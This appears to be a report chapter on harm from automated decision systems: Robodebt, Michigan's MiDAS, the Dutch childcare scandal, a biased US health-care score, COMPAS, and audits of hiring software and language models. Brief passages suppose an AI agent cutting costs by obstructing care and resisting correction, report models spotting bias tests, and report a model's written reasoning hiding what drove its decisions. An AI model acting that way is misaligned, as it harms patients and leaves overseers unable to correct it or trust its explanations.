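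The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The first misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the second misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

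Most of the responsibility for Robodebt lies with people. The software had technical faults, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match, but income averaging worked as its designers intended. Staff had also used the tax figures to raise debts by hand in an early version in 2015, so the rule could do harm without automation. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed 19 years to reach 381,000 people, and automation let it reach them in four, before the courts stopped it. The Royal Commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

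### Was Robodebt AI?

Anton van den Hengel, who directed an AI research centre in Adelaide, objected to treating Robodebt as a warning about AI. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), he described the scheme as "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He was right about the technology, since nobody trained a model on past cases and a clerk with a calculator could have done the income averaging. Robodebt is therefore very weak evidence about machine learning, and calling it an AI disaster stretches the term.

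A false debt does a person the same harm whether the software that produced it is simple or complex. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, notes that automated decisions are older than AI and include systems that only apply a payment formula.

It is fair to call Robodebt bad policy, but the software also mattered. Van den Hengel says that automation magnifies the impact of human decisions. Without automation, the department could have adopted the same unlawful rule but could not have applied it to so many people so quickly.

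More capable AI would not have fixed Robodebt's main problem, because no program can work out from an annual total what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. A better program might have identified people who probably had irregular work and sent their files to an officer, but the officer would still have had to ask the employer for the fortnightly figures, a step Robodebt was designed to avoid.

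### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years earlier, but it accused people of fraud, which is more serious than the debts Australia mostly alleged. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a US$47 million computer system for unemployment insurance. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it decided that people had committed fraud and imposed penalties on them, in many cases without any staff member looking at the file.

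Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in how MiDAS imported data. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Averaging quarterly wages was another cause, accounting for 72 per cent of the reversals in one group of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If somebody earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, averaging would give her US$500 for each of the 13 weeks, and she would seem to have hidden eight weeks of wages.

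Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state first checked 22,427 of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong. When the head of the agency was moved to another job, the Associated Press (2017) reported that at least 20,000 people had been falsely accused of fraud.

A larger review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 of these, or 70 per cent, and refunded US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Refunds averaged about US$470 per reversed case, but this figure counts only money the state had to give back. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. The audit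 also found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, because people would otherwise struggle to answer them.

In the larger review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. The cases weren't assigned at random, so the investigators' work may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a human check that leaves 44 per cent of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard. An investigator will make the same mistake as a computer if both average quarterly wages.

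The agency stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 and formalized that change in a legal agreement in a federal lawsuit in February 2017. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, after Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights.

The software probably caused a larger share of the harm in Michigan than in Australia, because it issued accusations based on incomplete data and without review. Managers were still responsible for giving it that authority. The state had also made its law less generous before MiDAS arrived. Steve Gray, who helped expose the false accusations and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". That is evidence that the state wanted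 to pay fewer people, but not that anyone meant MiDAS to accuse innocent people of fraud.

### When most of the people flagged are honest

Averaging was a bad test, but even a good test can flag more honest people than dishonest ones when fraud is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a benefits office's 1,000,000 claimants are committing fraud, and its software catches 90 per cent of them and clears 95 per cent of honest claimants. The software would flag 9,000 dishonest claimants and 49,500 honest ones.

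| | Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 people flagged, or about 15 per cent, are committing fraud. The software wrongly flags only a small share of honest people, but there are 99 honest people for every dishonest one, so the people it wrongly flags outnumber the frauds it catches. For even half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 9,000 frauds, the software would have to clear about 99.1 per cent of honest people.

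Such a test can still be useful, because about 15 of every hundred files it flags involve fraud, compared with one of every hundred picked at random. But an office that treated every flag as proof would accuse 49,500 honest people. If its staff could check only 20,000 files a year, they would need almost three years to check one round of flags. Managers who want results sooner will be tempted to skip the check.

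A larger share of the flags will be wrong if the office has already dealt with the most suspicious cases. If only 0.2 per cent of the remaining million claimants are committing fraud, the same software would catch 1,800 frauds and flag 49,900 honest people, so only about 3 per cent of its flags would be right. Robodebt's planners overlooked a similar effect. They assumed that the hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in past years represented a great deal of money, but staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so strongest cases from each year. The Royal Commission thought those cases had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

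A Danish model that uses nationality to look for people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits has produced a similar proportion of false alarms, according to Amnesty International. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90 per cent of the cases the model opened turned out not to be fraud. That figure alone doesn't show that the model is worse than choosing files at random. Amnesty also objects to the use of nationality, and that objection would apply even if the model were more accurate. In Computer Weekly, Amnesty's David Nolan warns that Sweden could be heading for a scandal like the Dutch one, and complains that the authorities won't explain how their system works. These criticisms come from a campaign group, not a court or regulator, and official secrecy makes them hard to check.

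### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this a risk classification model and describes it as self-learning, meaning that it adjusted itself based on past cases, so unlike Robodebt it was machine learning. When an application received a high score, an official reviewed it but received no explanation of what had raised the score.

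One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's claim that this gave people of other nationalities higher scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's processing of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

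The score selected people for checks, but the size of their debts depended on the law and how officials and judges read it. If parents couldn't account for all their childcare costs, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share could owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until 2019. The parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised officials, ministers, the courts and parliament. The government resigned the following month.

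The software's share of the harm was smaller here than in Michigan. It directed suspicion at certain people, unfairly because it used citizenship, but under a proportionate law most of them would have owed little or nothing. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because the parents used the same childminding agency, and they didn't need a score to do so.

De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother over eight benefit years. Part of that claim was justified. The authority also deducted the money from her housing and healthcare benefits, and in 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her with €1,359 a month. She said she lost her home twice. The state has paid her €197,092, all of which she says went on debts. A court in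 The Hague has since ruled that the state is also liable to her three children because the state should have foreseen the damage to the whole family.

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) puts the average compensation per victim at over €40,000, for a total of more than €1.7 billion. But the number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) repeats the claim and says the ministry won't ask for the money back. If NRC is right, the affair had perhaps half as many direct victims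 as the official count, and the mistaken payments delayed help for the real ones.

Parents can claim more if, for example, they lost a job or a house. Around 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that on 3 June the Council of State found that decisions on parents' actual losses had stopped completely. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), the main foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month in September, and the responsible minister said it would need to complete at least 675.

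## How can an accurate score still harm the people it scores?

The benefit checks in Australia and Michigan harmed people by getting the facts wrong, and better data would have spared many of them. But a score can do harm even when it accurately predicts what its developers chose to predict. They may have chosen a poor proxy, as they did with a score for allocating medical care. A score's flags can also be correct equally often for two groups, even though the score wrongly flags a much larger share of one group than of the other.

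### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on scores to find the patients who need the extra care most. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores, which has the same fault as Brauner and Chan's example of a bad proxy, described earlier.

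Outside researchers usually see only such software's scores. This team also had its input data, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

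The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It didn't use race. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of US$35,541 for Black patients and US$34,059 for White patients.

The score was much less fair as a measure of illness. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost about US$1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other possible obstacles to care, such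 as transport, work, distrust of doctors and doctors' attitudes. A better forecast of cost wouldn't have helped, because spending on Black patients really was lower.

The researchers estimated how this affected selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a real programme has to predict. It also shows only who would be offered extra care, not how many people became sicker without it.

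### Changing the label

A label is the recorded outcome that a program learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the health-care score as a well-known case of label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
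|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The selected group then accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to control its budget might still prefer to predict cost, so the choice of what to predict depends partly on the programme's purpose.

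The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

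The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the new label could also understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

### COMPAS and the two complaints about it

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica tested it on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its results for Black and White defendants were:

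| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of White defendants as higher risk. It also made the opposite mistake, called a false negative, by giving low scores to 28 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 48 per cent of the White ones.

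COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Police rearrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants with higher scores and 59 per cent of the White ones, so a judge who saw a higher score had about the same reason for concern whether the defendant was Black or White.

ProPublica and Northpointe divided by different totals. ProPublica counted how many of the people who were not rearrested had received a higher score, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with higher scores were rearrested. Both calculations were correct, but a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

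### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imbalance like this was unavoidable. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no flag performs for a group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
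- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags.

They are related by an identity, an equation that always holds:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags per correct flag. Their product is the number of wrong flags per reoffender. Multiplying that by p/(1 − p), the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, gives the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender.

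Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same PPV of 0.6 and the same FNR of 0.4, but different base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, three in five of the people flagged go on to reoffend. But the group with the higher reoffending rate has more people flagged, and so more flagged wrongly, out of a smaller number who won't reoffend. A non-reoffender in that group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group.

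In the Broward data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. Because these rates differ, if a high score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Some critics thought ProPublica should have set a higher cutoff for calling somebody risky, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance in error rates at a higher cutoff too.

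*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, reaches a similar conclusion for probability scores with no cutoff. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. The average score in each group must then equal its base rate, p, the share of the group who reoffend. If reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score, y, then px + (1 − p)y = p in each group, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). When p differs between the groups, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the score predicts everyone perfectly.

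### What the proof leaves to judgement

Chouldechova's result holds for any method of sorting people into two classes, including a human judge's. When base rates differ, a method with equal PPVs can't also have equal error rates unless every flag is right or it catches no reoffenders. The result doesn't show that the gap in Broward County had to be as large as it was, or which measure should be equal.

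Chouldechova's three choices are to accept unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal PPVs. Each has a drawback. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants, while keeping the PPVs equal, would have given low scores to about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28 per cent. In the invented example above, setting both groups' false positive and false negative rates at 40 per cent would make a flag correct 60 per cent of the time in one group and 39 per cent in the other.

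She thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice. Officials could move toward this by setting a different cutoff for each group, but they would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

The right choice depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score leads to jail, false positives may lose their freedom, but if it leads to drug treatment or help with housing, false negatives may miss out on that help. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and that a score can pass a statistical test and still do harm because of how an institution uses it.

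Researchers also disagree about whether COMPAS treats race as a sign of risk. Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* argues that ProPublica misjudged how the secret formula uses age, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. It also reports that a model using only age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. These arguments make it less likely that deliberate or hidden use of race explains the imbalance, but they don't reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

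ProPublica's exact percentages also deserve some caution, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data. A deeper problem is that a new arrest is only a proxy for a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the recorded base rates will differ even when the true rates don't. COMPAS may therefore have the same problem as the health-care score, and equal PPVs for rearrest would not guarantee equal PPVs for crime.

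### When a score shapes its own data

When an institution acts on a score, its actions affect the records that developers use to build the next version of the scoring system. This can make a mistake look like a correct prediction.

Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and each police patrol records 20 a month wherever it goes. If six patrols work in the first district and four in the second, they will record 120 offences in the first and 80 in the second. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to these records will send six and four again, so the gap in the records will persist even though the districts have the same number of offences. If the police instead send eight patrols to the first district and two to the second, they will record 160 offences and 40 the next month, and the program will seem to have been right.

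In 2016, Lum and Isaac applied PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, to records of drug arrests in Oakland, California. According to Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*, a Greek commentary on algorithms in court, they found that the program would have sent police mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods. The test shows what the program would have recommended, not what police did. The effect should be weaker for burglary, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which police find mostly in the places they patrol.

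A feedback loop can form even if nobody retrains the formula. ProPublica found that people with more prior offences tended to receive higher COMPAS scores. An arrest that happens only because of heavier policing adds to a person's record and can raise the next score. A defendant jailed because of a high score might also lose his job and become more likely to reoffend, which would make the original score look accurate.

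The health-care score could have a similar problem. Care programmes increase some kinds of spending, such as primary care, so patients the score selects may have higher costs later, while costs for those it misses stay low. Retraining the score on those costs would strengthen the original bias. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't demonstrate such a loop, and their checks ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

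### What has happened to the two scores

It is still unclear whether the manufacturer put the corrected label into the product that hospitals buy. In 2019 the researchers said they hoped to include the improvements in a future version. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, published in January 2025, still describes the biased algorithm in the present tense and says it drives care for more than 70 million Americans, but the article cites earlier work, so it is weak evidence about what hospitals use now. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* mentions the corrected algorithm but says the original findings may apply only to one medical centre, which is hard to accept given the manufacturer's own national check.

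COMPAS is still in use. The District of Columbia Department of Corrections' *Risk and Needs Assessment and Additional Screenings* (2025) replaced it with a newer version, COMPAS-R, in its procedures from 3 March 2025. Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, an overview that includes a case from 2025, lists COMPAS among the tools that American courts use before trial and at sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* in 2016, although the defendant couldn't examine its secret method. The court required written warnings about the score, but these don't let a defendant check whether his own score is right.

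Prison authorities are also adopting other scores. Michigan plans to begin testing one in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the non-profit Recidiviz. It will sort prisoners into five security levels, which staff committees did before, according to *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026). The prisons department says this will improve predictions of violence by about 30 per cent, but hasn't explained how it calculated the figure. bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені* says nobody yet knows whether the software will make decisions or only advise staff.

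bzh.life recounts ProPublica's 2025 report on TIGER, a score used in Louisiana to predict reoffending. TIGER rated Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, as a moderate risk. He had no disciplinary violations in prison, but the score prevented him from applying for parole.

### A bad label and a bad objective

The health-care score resembles the first step in the argument about advanced AI, where people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. The manufacturer had a sensible reason to predict cost, and cost tracked illness well enough to pass the usual tests of accuracy. But cost missed some illness, and that omission affected patients across the country. The case supports Russell's claim that competent people can specify the wrong objective without noticing.

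The similarity ends when a system chooses actions to advance its objective. The health-care software forecast spending but did nothing to change it. An AI agent with the objective of reducing spending might discover that it could do so by making appointments harder to get, and a more capable agent would probably find more such methods. It might also resist correction, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

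## What is known about harm from hiring software?

Researchers could show what was wrong with the American health-care score because they had its input data, its scores and the patients' later medical records. Few people outside the industry have comparable data for hiring software. The evidence consists of an abandoned prototype, a legal settlement, many experiments on language models, and a large American lawsuit in which no court has found discrimination. This evidence shows that hiring software can treat people differently because of their sex, race or age, but it doesn't establish how many people today's products have harmed.

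### What the software does at each stage

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's business software. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog report on the company's court filings, describes three of the software's features for the early stages of hiring. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how closely an application fits the job, and Fetch picks out past applicants whom a recruiter might consider for a new vacancy. Each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to set them up.

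The effect of a mistake depends on the stage of hiring. An applicant with a wrongly low match score may be too far down the list for the recruiter to reach. If a search of past applicants misses someone, she gets no rejection because she never knew about the vacancy. Automatic rejection removes a person before anyone reads the application. At a later stage, applicants may answer set questions on camera, and software such as HireVue's assesses their answers. Nearly all the audits described below used written applications, so they provide little evidence about recorded interviews.

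University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The university's researchers tested how much protection this review gives. They showed 528 people a job description and five CVs, from two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The resulting paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), reports that some participants saw no AI recommendations, while others saw neutral or racially biased ones. Participants were willing to follow the biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious.

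### Amazon and iTutorGroup

In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for scoring job applicants. Engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it had learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's". Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, use the example of the colleges to show why deleting the most obvious references to sex or race doesn't solve the problem. Amazon's engineers removed the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that the program wouldn't use other substitutes for sex.

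Amazon said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence of how a model can learn to discriminate from an employer's past hiring, but it doesn't document anyone being denied a job.

In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay US$365,000 but denied wrongdoing.

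The alleged rule only had to compare an applicant's age with a number, although people often describe the case as the first AI hiring settlement in the United States. If the EEOC was right, the employer deliberately discriminated by age and used software to do it. A model trained on past cases usually contains no such rule for an investigator to find.

### How a paired-CV test works

Researchers can still test such a model by doing what that applicant did, on a much larger scale. They write pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, usually a name that is much more common among White or Black Americans, or among men or women. If the model consistently treats the two versions differently, that detail must be the reason. Economists first used this method on human employers.

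In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest tests of this kind. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 American job adverts, making 24,024 pairs. They then told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, the only pairs that show a preference. The candidate with the White name got the "yes" in 953 of these and the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

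If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs that went each way. Here it is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Newer models and the opposite preference

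Much of the public discussion still relies on an experiment that Wilson and Caliskan published in 2024. They used 554 CVs, 571 job descriptions and three language models that convert a text into a list of numbers. They had each model rank the CVs by how similar their numbers were to the job description's, then looked at who was in the top 10 per cent. White-associated names did better in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. Black men's names did worst, and did not beat White men's names in any test.

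These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so they don't mean that the models selected White candidates 85 per cent of the time. The researchers picked White names that were about five and a half times as common as the Black men's names, to match the American population, so part of the difference may come from how often a name appears in a model's training text. The models are also older than the chatbots that most recent audits have tested, and of a different kind.

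Gao and colleagues found that newer models often favour Black or female names instead. In this selection of their results, a positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
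| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The race and gender gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are both too small to distinguish from zero. The largest preference for Black names was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model from 2024, and the largest for women's names was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. But the panel had only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence that models in general changed between 2023 and 2024.

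Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. They suspect this comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers correct a model's behaviour, including its biases. Gao and colleagues favour the same explanation. Neither team had the access to training needed to confirm it.

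Other audits found larger or more complicated effects. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study in which five models gave about 361,000 invented CVs scores out of 100. All five gave women higher scores, but most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men with the same qualifications, and Black men 0.30 points below. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would raise a Black woman's chance of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4. Comparing only Black applicants with White ones would largely hide both effects, because they mostly cancel out when men and women are combined.

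*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 large language models by having them choose between a man's CV and a woman's for 700 job descriptions. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that neither sex had better CVs overall. The models picked the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. When they rated the same CVs one at a time, the difference between the sexes was negligible.

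In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether telling a model not to discriminate works. In a simple test it did, leaving gaps of less than 2 percentage points between groups of candidates. They then kept the warnings against bias but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

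In a review of 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the applicant's race or sex changed, the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who checked those explanations for bias would have seen no sign of it. A more effective remedy was to find the directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to race and sex and set them to a neutral value. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most employers don't have.

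Some recent results still show a disadvantage for women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests how the wording of a job advert affects the scores that six freely downloadable models give candidates. The models scored women lower when adverts used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness. The effect size was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that women score lower in every comparison. Language that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-White candidates by more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. The main cause was an explicit label for the candidate's sex or race, which American CVs seldom include.

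### Why the audits disagree

The audits tested different models, but that can't fully explain their conflicting results. Two of them tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one found that it favoured men while the other found that it favoured women. One asked the model for a yes or no and the other for a score out of 100, and they built their CVs differently.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried to measure how much the design of an audit affects its result. They sent five current models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people together. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. With that many, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. None of the 36 was significant after the correction.

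These results don't prove that the models are fair. In the hiring test, Black names still received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a small difference in the same direction as in several other audits. The researchers could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in rankings of job applicants, but not for loans or emergency patients.

A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as race or sex. The first person listed gained 0.11 places on average, and Rozado also found that most of the models he tested favoured whichever CV came first. Losing a job because of list order is hardly fairer than losing it because of a name, though no law protects people who are listed second.

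Models may also behave differently when an audit is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups, and the models always ranked them equally. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models called it a bias test 89 per cent of the time without any prompting. The models may have ranked the candidates equally because they were equally good, rather than to hide a preference, since they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the CVs, the models identified it in only 2 per cent of their answers.

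Careless analysis also makes the evidence harder to interpret. At one point Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to have found that rewording the instructions reversed the result, with a shift of 0.32 points, but the shift fell to 0.01 after they noticed that the two racial groups had been attached to different applications. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed published tests of hiring tools and found that 75 per cent of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether repeating the test would give a similar result.

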